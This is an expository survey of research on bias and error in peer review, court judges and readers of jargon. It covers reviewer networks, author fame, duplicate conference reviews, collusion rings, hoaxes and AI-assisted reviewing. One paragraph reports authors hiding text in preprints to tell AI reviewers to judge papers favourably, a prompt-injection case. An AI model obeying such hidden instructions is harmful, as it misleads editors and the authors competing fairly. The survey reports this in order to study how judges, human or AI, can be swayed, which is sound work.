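Teplitskiy and colleagues studied reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, which asks reviewers to judge whether research is scientifically valid and to ignore how important or original it is. On a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), reviewers scored a manuscript about 0.11 points higher for each step closer they were to its authors in the co-authorship network.

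Co-authors of an author's co-authors gave higher scores than people further away in the network, although neither group had much to gain. Simple nepotism doesn't explain this well, because it would show up mainly among friends and collaborators. Teplitskiy and colleagues think that people close together in the network belong to the same school of thought, and so accept the same methods and assumptions. If so, barring an author's collaborators from reviewing would remove only part of the preference, and editors would also need reviewers from rival schools.

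The study has no separate measure of validity, so it is unclear whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh. Editors also did not assign reviewers at random, which makes the evidence weaker than Boudreau and colleagues'. Still, authors who are allowed to nominate reviewers can benefit from the pattern without breaking a rule, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found that distance in the network strongly predicted whom authors nominated.

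An author's name can influence reviewers who have no connection with the author. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who had won the Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

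The text was the same each time, so many of these experts must have been wrong. If the paper deserved rejection, 77% of those who saw Smith's name were wrong not to recommend it. If it didn't, 65% of those who saw Inoua's name were wrong to recommend rejection. An author's record can be useful evidence, as Goldman argued, but a novice needs it more than a specialist who can read the whole paper. The experiment used only one paper, with an unusually famous author, and ordinary differences in reputation probably have a smaller effect.

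Uchida (2025) tested the effect of showing reviewers the authors' names across a whole conference. Each of 657 papers went to two reviewers who could see the names and two who could not. Hiding names narrowed the gaps in scores and acceptances between students and established researchers, and between lower- and higher-ranked institutions. It made no significant difference to gaps between men and women. Five years later, the papers that anonymous review would have selected had done about as well in citations and publication as those chosen with names visible. Those chosen with names visible should have had an advantage, because famous authors probably attract citations partly through their fame. The reviewers therefore seem to have learned little from the names that they could not learn from the papers.

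### The same papers before two committees

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, tested how much the decision on a paper depends on which reviewers it gets. Each time, they sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. In 2021, neither committee knew that the other existed. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the two years.

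| NeurIPS duplicate reviews | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected disagreement if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its review, even though submissions had grown more than fivefold between the two experiments. The 2021 disagreement rate is slightly too low because it counts 118 withdrawn papers as cases of agreement. The committees disagreed on 27% of the papers that received two verdicts.

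The committees agreed least on which papers were best. In 2021, one chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The two committees also reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous.

Some of this disagreement may arise because papers have no single true rank. When the 2021 organisers asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, the co-authors disagreed with each other about a third of the time. Many papers were also borderline. Disagreement in 2021 falls to 16% if decisions that an area chair had marked as open to change count as agreeing with the neighbouring verdict.

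Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked for the source of the 2014 disagreements. They had run that year's conference, and they split each review score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + general leniency of the reviewer + personal opinion of this paper

After Cortes and Lawrence removed differences in leniency, about half the variation in scores came from judgments that reviewers shared and half from opinions particular to each reviewer. More reviewers per paper would average out some of the individual opinion. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part objective quality, but their model measures only what reviewers have in common, which would include any prejudice or mistake that runs through the field. They give the example of committees that accept papers according to the number of references, whose decisions would be consistent but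 not correct.

They also counted citations seven years after the conference. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores barely correlated with later citations (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among 680 rejected papers they traced to other outlets, those with higher scores received more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising weak papers but poor at recognising strong ones.

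The result for accepted papers may also arise because all of them had already scored well, and a relationship is hard to detect among papers with such similar scores. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, found the same problem, known as restriction of range, in data on NIH grants. Li avoids much of this problem by using rejected applications.

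Every study that scores reviewers by citations has a deeper problem, because the scientists who cite a paper belong to the same community as those who reviewed it. If a field shares a false belief, a paper that supports it may pass review easily and collect hundreds of citations, which will make the reviewers look perceptive. Papers also attract citations for being useful, early, famous or controversial. Acceptance is an even worse measure, since it only records what the reviewers and editors decided. Whether a finding replicates comes closer to ground truth, but most studies are never repeated.

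### Rings, hoaxes and hidden text

Authors can also win by cheating. In 2014 the publisher SAGE retracted 60 articles from the *Journal of Vibration and Control*. *The Peer-Review Scam* (Ferguson, Marcus and Oransky, 2014) describes how the scheme came to light. An author told the editor that two people claiming to be reviewing his paper had emailed him. Reviewers don't normally contact authors, so the publisher wrote to the two scientists at their universities. One replied that he had not sent the message and did not work in that field. A 14-month investigation then uncovered about 130 suspicious reviewer accounts.

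In a *collusion ring*, real researchers secretly agree to favour each other's papers when reviewing them. *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) reported that such rings had operated at computer science conferences, but did not name the people involved. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) simulated rings in realistic conference data to test whether software could detect them from the papers reviewers asked to review. In one dataset, colluders who escaped detection were assigned up to 30% of the other members' papers. Organisers can limit the damage by assigning papers partly at random, much as drawing jurors late makes them harder to target.

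Rings corrupt the choice of judges, so they are weak evidence of whether honest experts are easy to fool. Hoaxes test that more directly, because the hoaxer knows that the paper is bad. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a deliberately absurd article about quantum gravity in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, and then revealed the hoax. The editors were insiders in cultural studies with no expertise in physics, and they had not sent the article to a physicist. Its style and politics suited the journal.

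For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, Bohannon (2013) sent versions of a fake cancer study with serious scientific flaws to 304 open-access journals. By the time he published his account in *Science*, 157 had accepted it and 98 had rejected it. Only 36 submissions drew comments on any of the scientific problems, and 16 of those were accepted anyway. Many of the journals appeared to have done no review, so the high acceptance rate is mainly evidence about publishers that collect fees without providing expert review. Bohannon didn't test subscription journals for comparison.

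In 2018 Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian revealed that they had written 20 hoax papers for journals in gender studies and related fields, seven of which had been accepted. They stopped after a paper about dogs in parks attracted ridicule online and journalists began asking about its fictitious author. The hoaxers argued that these fields accept nonsense if it reaches the approved political conclusions. That would be gamesmanship against insider judges, but they did not submit comparable papers with the opposite conclusions, or submit hoaxes in other disciplines. Some of the papers also relied on invented data, and reviewers in any field usually take data on trust.

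A newer trick targets reviewers who hand their work to a chatbot. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported finding 17 preprints, by authors at 14 institutions in eight countries, with hidden text telling AI systems to review the paper favourably. One author defended the text as a trap for lazy reviewers. The discovery shows that some authors were trying to influence an AI judge, but not that any paper was accepted as a result. They had some reason to try. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR 2024, another machine-learning conference, had used AI to help write their reviews.

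### Newcomers and AI systems as reviewers

Conferences are running out of experienced reviewers. AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to handle them. Its committee nearly tripled in a year, which must have brought in many people with little reviewing experience.

Inexperience does not necessarily lower the quality of reviews. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, recruited junior researchers whom the machine-learning conference ICML would not normally have invited. They selected about fifty based on a trial review and guided them through the process. Senior committee members rated the newcomers' reviews above those of the regular reviewers. Because the newcomers had passed a selection test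 and received extra help, the result is better evidence about carefully chosen and guided novices than about novices in general. They also knew the subject, so they were inexperienced insiders rather than lay judges.

At the ICLR conference in 2025, Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected half of about 45,000 reviews for private feedback from an AI system. The system pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, but did not judge the papers. Reviewers could ignore the feedback. Of those who received it, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Other researchers, who did not know which version was which, found the revised reviews clearer and more informative.

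Reviewers who revised their reviews added an average of 80 words, but they may have been more conscientious than the others. The fairer comparison, which includes everyone selected for feedback, showed an effect of 14 extra words. Reviewers in the feedback group were also more likely to change their scores after authors replied. They may have been paying closer attention to the replies, but it isn't known whether the new scores were more accurate.

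AAAI went further and had an AI system write reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the system wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. It gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The largest gap, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was for identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor issues. Nearly half of the committee members who answered agreed that the AI had overlooked something a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of a paper.

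These are opinions about reviews from people who chose to respond. Authors, who have an interest in the outcome, liked the AI reviews more than committee members did. The overall averages are also hard to interpret because authors supplied about two-thirds of the ratings of human reviews but less than a third of the ratings of AI reviews.

Having one AI system read every submission also creates a risk, because any bias in its reviews affects all 22,977 papers rather than the handful that one human reviewer sees. Authors can learn that bias by running their drafts through a similar model before they submit. AAAI limited this risk by keeping at least two human reviewers on every paper and leaving the decision to people.

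Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on published papers into which they had inserted errors, so that they knew what a good reviewer should find. The system caught substantially more of these errors than an AI model that was simply asked for a review.

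## Laboratory experiments: are professionals harder to sway?

Court records show how often judges and juries disagree, but not what changed anyone's mind. In an experiment, researchers can give two groups the same case but include in one group's copy a detail that should not affect the decision. If the groups' decisions differ by more than chance can explain, the detail influenced them. Researchers can tell this without knowing which decision was right.

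Two American law professors, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski, and a federal magistrate judge, Andrew Wistrich, ran most of the experiments of this kind on serving judges. They gave invented cases to judges at training conferences. Their work shows that irrelevant details sway judges, but it rarely shows whether judges are harder to sway than laypeople, because they seldom gave laypeople the same cases.

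### Numbers that pull the award

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested 265 judges at five conferences. In one case, a delivery truck had hit a schoolteacher, who lost his right arm. The company admitted fault, so the judge only had to set the damages. Before the trial, the judge had chaired settlement talks, which failed. Some judges read that the teacher's lawyer had demanded $10 million in those talks, others read that he had demanded $175,000, and the rest saw no figure. All of them read a reminder that settlement talks are not admissible evidence.

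Judges who saw the $10 million demand awarded an average of $2.2 million, compared with $808,000 in the matching group that saw no figure. Judges who saw the $175,000 demand awarded an average of $612,000, compared with $1.4 million in their matching group. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, in which people estimating an uncertain number start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little.

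A demand carries some information, because a plaintiff who would settle for $175,000 may not think the injury is worth millions. But in an earlier experiment by the same team, the number carried almost no information (*Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich 2007). The defendant asked the judge to dismiss a serious injury claim because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. All but two of the judges rejected the request as baseless. Those who had ruled on it still awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1.25 million among judges who never saw it.

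A panel of judges would not remove this anchoring error, because the demands moved low, middling and high awards in the same direction. If all the judges had seen the $10 million figure, their average award would still be too high. A lawyer can produce this shared error at will by naming a number.

### What judges could and could not disregard

The 2005 study included six other kinds of information that a judge should set aside. In every case except the police search, judges first ruled on whether they could use the information. For those five cases, the last column of the table covers only the judges who ruled that they could not use it.

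| Information to disregard | Decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's private admission to his lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 25 of 45 (56%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted of sexual assault | 27 of 55 (49%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |
| Plaintiff's old fraud conviction | Median damages | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Gave the minimum sentence | 12 of 12 | 6 of 13 (46%) |
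| What a police search turned up | Found the search justified | 11 of 46 (24%) | 13 of 47 (28%) |
| Confession obtained after police refused a lawyer | Convicted of robbery | 9 of 51 (18%) | 11 of 53 (21%) |

The first two rows show large effects. In the sexual assault case, judges who excluded the complainant's history still convicted far less often than judges who never saw it, even though they had presumably thought it less relevant than the 13 who admitted it. Of all 48 judges who saw the history, whether they admitted or excluded it, 17% convicted. The effect of the fraud conviction was weaker and could be due to chance.

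A majority vote would make the problem in the sexual assault case worse. At these rates, a majority of eleven judges drawn at random and voting without discussion would convict about 48% of the time without the history and about 1% of the time with it. The second figure is based on the votes of only 35 judges, but the direction of the effect follows from Condorcet's arithmetic.

Judges resisted in the last two rows. The confession included a detail the police had not told the suspect, that the robber had thrown away his mask and gun outside the shop, so a careful reader would have been nearly certain the suspect was guilty. All but one of the 54 judges excluded the confession, and those who excluded it convicted hardly more often than judges who had never seen it. The search result is more surprising, because people who know how something turned out usually overestimate how predictable it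 was. This *hindsight bias* would have led judges to think the police had better grounds for searching.

These two results are less certain than they look. Wistrich and colleagues calculate that the search experiment had an 87% chance of detecting a 30-percentage-point shift, but only a 57% chance of detecting a 20-point shift. It is also easier to acquit a guilty man in a hypothetical case than to release one in a real case.

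Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may be more careful when a higher court is likely to review the decision. A conviction or a ruling on a search often leads to an appeal, whereas an acquittal usually cannot be appealed. Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges were simply taking constitutional rights more seriously, since judges have no obvious reason to treat a lawyer's confidential conversations with less care. For the search case, Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the law is so intricate that judges are wary of trusting a first impression. The researchers thought of both explanations after seeing the results, and neither has been tested directly.

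Judges may also have followed their own sense of justice despite the rules. A judge who learns that a plaintiff has privately admitted having no case may not want to reward him. This explanation is less plausible for the settlement demands, which raised awards in one version and lowered them in the other.

### Quick answers and hindsight

Guthrie and colleagues also gave judges a three-question reasoning test in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the judges had to work out the price of the ball. Most people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

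One question on the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asks for the price of the ball. Of 252 Florida trial judges who answered all three questions, 71 gave the correct answer, 5 cents, and 175 said 10 cents. The judges averaged 1.23 correct answers out of three, compared with 1.18 for students at the University of Michigan and 1.43 for students at Harvard. About 31% of the judges got none right and 15% got all three. Scores were unrelated to how long a judge had served.

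The judges also estimated how many of their colleagues would answer correctly. On the bat-and-ball question, those who said 10 cents expected 91% to get it right, while those who gave the correct answer expected 65%. This is a warning about AISI's suggestion of giving more weight to confident judgements. (The judges were estimating their colleagues' success, which is only an indirect measure of their own confidence.)

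In a statistical problem closer to legal work, federal magistrate judges had to estimate how likely it was that carelessness caused an accident. A barrel had fallen from a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers there secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time, and a properly secured one 1% of the time.

If there are 100,000 barrels, workers secure 100 of them carelessly, and 90 of those fall. Of the other 99,900, 999 fall. So carelessness caused 90 of the 1,089 falls, or 8.3%. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25%, and about as many chose 76 to 100%, apparently mistaking the 90% figure for the answer. Guthrie and colleagues note that fewer than 20% of doctors solved a nearly identical medical problem. But the judges only had to choose one of four ranges, so some may have guessed correctly.

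Judges showed hindsight bias about the outcome of an appeal despite their legal knowledge. Each judge read about a prisoner whom a court had penalised for repeating a baseless claim, and learned that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, cancelled it or ordered a lighter one. They then said which outcome they would have expected. Among judges who learned that the penalty had been upheld, 82% said they would have predicted that outcome, compared with 28% and 40% in the other two groups. Predicting appeals is part of a judge's job, but the judges had no set procedure for doing it.

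### Do specialists do better?

Judges who hear only one kind of case might learn to avoid the mistakes it invites. In *Heuristics and Biases in Bankruptcy Judges* (2007), Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich gave bankruptcy judges invented cases designed to trigger common mental shortcuts. The judges resisted some shortcuts but relied on others, and the researchers concluded that specialisation does not produce better judgment. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2009) found that administrative law judges, who work inside government agencies and often specialise, decided mainly by intuition.

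Specialisation may still help when people learn how their judgments turned out. *Blinking on the Bench* cites evidence that insurers, who value claims for a living, are less prone to anchoring than ordinary people involved in lawsuits. Insurers learn what a claim eventually costs, but a trial judge may never learn whether an award was too high. Experience alone seems to protect people less. Years on the bench did not reduce the influence of the settlement demands, and experience has not protected people judging AI debates either.

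### Judges and laypeople on the same materials

Testing whether professionals are harder to sway requires comparing them directly with laypeople. When Wistrich and colleagues published their study, they knew of only one earlier experiment on how well judges disregard inadmissible evidence. In it, Landsman and Rakos gave the same injury case to judges and to adults eligible for jury service. Some participants learned that the defendant had made safety improvements after the accident, a fact that was inadmissible as evidence. Learning this affected judges and laypeople about equally. But the judges were told that a colleague had excluded the evidence, and they might have tried harder to ignore it if the ruling had been their own.

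In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues found a much larger professional advantage. They compared 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Everyone interpreted laws in invented cases, each with a politically charged detail that varied between versions. In one case, they decided whether people who had left water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. The legal question stayed the same, but the researchers changed who had left the water and why. In one version, the people were helping migrants.

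Members of the public tended to interpret the law to suit their cultural and political values, while judges and lawyers with opposed values largely agreed on what it meant. Kahan and colleagues attribute the difference to professional judgment, a trained habit of noticing the legally relevant features of a case. Law students were only slightly less biased than the public, which suggests that this habit takes more than a few terms of study to develop, although people who stay in the profession may also differ from those who leave it.

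The same judges were as divided as the public over risks such as climate change and legalising marijuana, so they had not become less partisan in general. Their training gave them a shared method for reading statutes but not for assessing risks.

The lawyers may have agreed on a mistaken reading of "litter", but the experiment can still show bias, because the word's meaning should not depend on who left the water. The result is strong evidence that professionals can resist a political appeal on questions their training has taught them to handle. The evidence does not cover decisions about which witness to believe or how much to award for a lost arm.

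A Swedish pilot study is closer to that kind of question. For *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2017) wrote to all 667 professional judges in Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 of the lay judges who sit with them. Replies came from 239 professionals and 372 lay judges. The case concerned an assault outside a cinema. A witness had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences, and the judges had to say how much this damaged his credibility. Some first had to list reasons why the conviction might matter and why it might not.

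| Weight given to the witness's conviction | Professionals, no list | Professionals, with list | Lay judges, no list | Lay judges, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 79% | 63% | 61% |
| Some | 20% | 21% | 30% | 30% |
| Clear or strong | 5% | 0% | 7% | 8% |
| Replies | 143 | 96 | 201 | 171 |

Lay judges gave the conviction more weight than professionals did, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but most people in every group gave it no weight. The professionals' restraint fits their training, but Zenker and colleagues did not assume that giving the conviction some weight was wrong. As some of the judges pointed out, a weapons trafficker might be a less reliable witness or have a grudge. The study shows that the groups differ, but not which was more accurate.

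### When laypeople fall back on credentials

Laypeople may be easier to sway when they cannot follow the evidence. In the 1996 experiment by Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, mock jurors watched a video of a trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. The researchers varied how complex the testimony was and how impressive the expert's credentials were. Credentials mattered only when the testimony was highly complex. Otherwise, jurors relied mainly on what the expert said.

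Relying on credentials was partly sensible. Goldman counts them among the cues a novice can reasonably use, and someone who can't assess the chemistry has little else to go on. But it also gives an expert with better credentials an incentive to be hard to understand.

Schuller, Terry and McKimmie (2005) later varied the expert's sex, which has no value as evidence. In a price-fixing case, mock jurors awarded more after complex testimony from a man than from a woman, but they awarded more after hearing the woman when the testimony was simple. This supports the idea that complexity changes how much a witness's identity matters. It is not a clean replication, because the expert's sex also mattered when the jurors could follow the argument.

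Neither experiment included professional judges. Even subject expertise does not fully protect people from being swayed. The finance researchers who reviewed Vernon Smith's paper could assess its content, but his name still changed their recommendations.

### Where professional habits help, and what else might

Professionals did best when their field had taught them a method for the exact question in front of them, such as reading a statute or deciding whether police had grounds for a search. They did worst when they had to choose a number or estimate a probability without such a method. The robbery case doesn't fully fit this pattern, since weighing the remaining evidence was a matter of judgment and the judges still resisted. A clear rule isn't enough either. The judges who applied the rule and found a conversation confidential still decided the case as if they had admitted it as evidence.

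When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* describes a meta-analysis of 48 studies, with 8,474 participants in total, which found that the excluded evidence still had a small but consistent effect on verdicts after this instruction. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason for it.

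Listing reasons on both sides had little effect in Sweden. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that it reduced the weight professionals gave to the conviction, and they call this weak evidence. For lay judges, the probability was 38%. The 87% may be too high, because fewer people replied when they had to write a list and the researchers dropped anyone who left it blank, so the judges who remained may have been more careful to begin with.

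Guthrie and colleagues recommend checklists that make judges consider each relevant factor, but their evidence comes from medicine. In one hospital study, a computerised reminder system reduced unsafe diagnostic work from 45.2% to 32.7% of cases. A reminder may be enough for a doctor who forgets to consider a disease, but it may not help a judge who has seen a $10 million demand and already knows it should not count. Guthrie and colleagues also suggest more written opinions, but acknowledge that having to give reasons improves some decisions and worsens others.

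Limiting the judge's choices has a more measurable effect. In the case of the broken promise, a drug dealer had told prosecutors that his operation had endangered a 15-year-old girl. If the judges had used this information, the sentencing guidelines would have called for at least 151 months in prison. The 13 judges who refused to use it stayed within the original range of 78 to 97 months. Their sentences averaged 86 months, eight more than the 78-month minimum that judges in the other group had chosen. The information still influenced the sentences, but the guidelines limited its effect. In a post for the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the researchers add that answering one misleading number with another does not help, because people tend to fix on one of the two.

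Wistrich and colleagues prefer to keep the information from the person who decides. One judge can handle the settlement talks and another the trial, or a judge can screen the evidence before a jury hears it. The groups that never saw the forbidden information give a good idea of what this would achieve. In the sexual assault case, the conviction rate was 49% in the group that never saw it and 20% in the group that did. The method works only if someone other than the final judge can recognise in advance what should be kept out. In a debate, the misleading number or detail may be part of the argument the judge has to hear.

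## Laboratory experiments: who is impressed by jargon

A judge can't keep an argument's wording from the jury the way he can keep out a confession. To test whether obscure wording wins approval, researchers give readers the same content in plainer and more technical versions and compare the ratings.

Readers might approve of jargon for three reasons. They may take it as a sign of competence, because people who know a subject usually know its vocabulary. They may value its precision, since a chemist can identify the reaction from "hydrolysis" but not from "the food broke down". Or they may favour a writer who sounds like a member of their own field.

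If readers take jargon as a sign of competence, it should impress mainly those who respect a field but cannot check what its experts write. If jargon is useful because it is precise, it should help only specialists, and only when the terms are relevant. If it marks membership in a field, insiders should like it even when it adds no information.

### Outsiders and a meaningless equation

In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly reported a hoax on 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other educated professionals. An actor playing "Dr. Fox", an expert with an impressive biography, lectured them on mathematical game theory in the training of doctors. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) describes the lecture as consisting of contradictions, meaningless phrases and references to unrelated topics. The listeners found it clear and stimulating, and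 none realised that it was nonsense. But the study had no comparison group that heard the same nonsense in plain words, so the actor's manner, jokes and false biography may have mattered more than his vocabulary.

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) isolated the effect of wording better by adding a single sentence. Eriksson recruited 200 people with postgraduate degrees through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job applications. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence that presented an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols matched nothing in either abstract. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

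| Field of reader's degree | Readers | Average rating advantage with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gains among graduates in the humanities, social science and education, but the study included too few medical graduates to draw a conclusion about them. The overall effect was modest, about a fifth of the standard deviation between readers.

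Many of the social scientists were probably judging work closer to their own field than the engineers were, but like the editors who published Sokal's hoax, they were taken in by material from another field. Reading more research did not help either. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100.

Eriksson did not test whether training in mathematics protected the scientists, who may have differed from the others in some other way. The experiment also had no version with an extra sentence in plain words, so the promise of a model might have raised the ratings without any symbols. And the scientists weren't especially good judges of the equation. A nonsense sentence ought to lower a paper's rating, but the drop in the scientists' ratings was too small to distinguish from zero.

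### Irrelevant neuroscience, from novices to professors

Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested whether people who know a field resist its jargon when the jargon is irrelevant. They wrote good and bad explanations for 18 psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some readers saw versions that added irrelevant information about brain scans and the frontal lobe.

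The readers were 81 novices, 22 students taking a neuroscience course and 48 experts. According to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), all three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students but not among experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with it. So taking a course was not enough to keep the students from being swayed, though 22 is a small group.

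Väth and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 430 people, from readers without a high-school diploma to neuroscience professors. Each rated up to four explanations on a scale from −3 to 3. The last column of the table, calculated from their statistical model, shows the effect of adding irrelevant neuroscience divided by the effect of giving a good explanation instead of a bad one.

| Reader's expertise | Readers | Effect of irrelevant neuroscience |
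|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 37 | +1.4 |
| High-school diploma | 124 | +1.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | +0.6 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | +0.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | −0.3 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | −0.8 |

For readers whose education ended with high school, a pointless sentence about the brain was worth about as much as a real explanation, but for neuroscience academics it counted against the writer. The figures for each level are approximate because they come from a model in which the effect changes steadily from one level to the next. The lower levels also measure general education, not knowledge of neuroscience, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

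This pattern fits the idea that readers rely on jargon as a sign of competence only when they cannot judge the content. It is evidence against the idea that experts like their own field's vocabulary wherever it appears. But neuroscientists may have a special reason to dislike seeing their field's terms used as decoration, and they might be more forgiving of jargon that looked relevant.

Although the experts resisted the jargon, Väth and colleagues found that the gap between ratings of good and bad explanations did not grow significantly with expertise. Across all readers, good explanations averaged only 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and some experienced academics gave mere restatements two or three points. An earlier study by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences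 and philosophy. It found a much wider gap among experts, 1.53 against −0.66. Scientists from other fields still preferred explanations with irrelevant neuroscience, so scientific training in general does not seem to be enough to prevent this.

The effect is fairly reliable among laypeople but small on average, according to a meta-analysis of 60 experiments cited by Väth and colleagues. It was weaker for jury verdicts than for how satisfying people found an explanation, so a judge who enjoys the jargon may still decide the case on other grounds. The topic also matters. Over 14 years, Väth's team gave one of Weisberg's explanations to 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen. On a scale from −2 to 2, the students rated the good explanation lower with the neuroscience (0.28) than without it (0.83).

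Readers may also be responding to something other than jargon. Neither longer text nor pictures explain the effect. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found in an experiment that brain images added nothing to the appeal of explanations that already mentioned the brain. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found that people also favoured explanations in other sciences that referred to a more fundamental field, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. People may believe that explanations in terms of smaller parts are better, whatever the wording. But Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, could not reproduce this broader effect in three preregistered studies.

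### Why empty explanations gain most

Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, explain why jargon helps a writer in some experiments and hurts in others. Across nine experiments with 6,698 laypeople, they varied how much an explanation explained. One topic was why some sweets give off light when crushed. The circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". The complete one described how crushing sugar produces static electricity, which discharges. They either added jargon, such as "charged leptons collide", or replaced plain words with it.

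The table gives the change in ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the version in plain words.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replaces plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replaces plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

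Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular, and it never made them easier to understand. Even with jargon, circular explanations scored well below complete ones written in plain words.

Here jargon helped only the empty explanations, so a debater with a weak case has more reason to use it than a debater with a strong one. In a contest, that is more worrying than a general taste for jargon, which both sides could exploit.

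Readers thought that writers who used jargon were more expert, even when the explanation was complete, but jargon did not make complete explanations more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore doubt that the writer's apparent competence is the main reason jargon makes circular explanations more satisfying. They propose that laypeople notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. Someone who reads that food waste undergoes chemical changes, "specifically, hydrolysis and acidogenesis", may suppose that a chemist would understand the missing step from those two words.

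Jargon made explanations more satisfying to readers even when Cruz and Lombrozo used invented terms such as "dryholysis", so readers cannot have been learning anything from the terms. In one of these experiments, each person read a single mock social media post, with or without invented jargon, and the jargon raised satisfaction by about 0.3 points. The increase was about 0.4 points when each person read both kinds of explanation, as a judge might when hearing two debaters.

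Jargon therefore impresses readers who don't know the field only if they also trust that its terms mean something and that the writer has used them properly. Cruz and Lombrozo expect more sceptical readers to react differently, but did not test this. Long everyday words, which don't suggest special knowledge, seem to have the opposite effect. *From complexity to clarity* cites evidence that people think scientists are more intelligent when they write "job" instead of "occupation".

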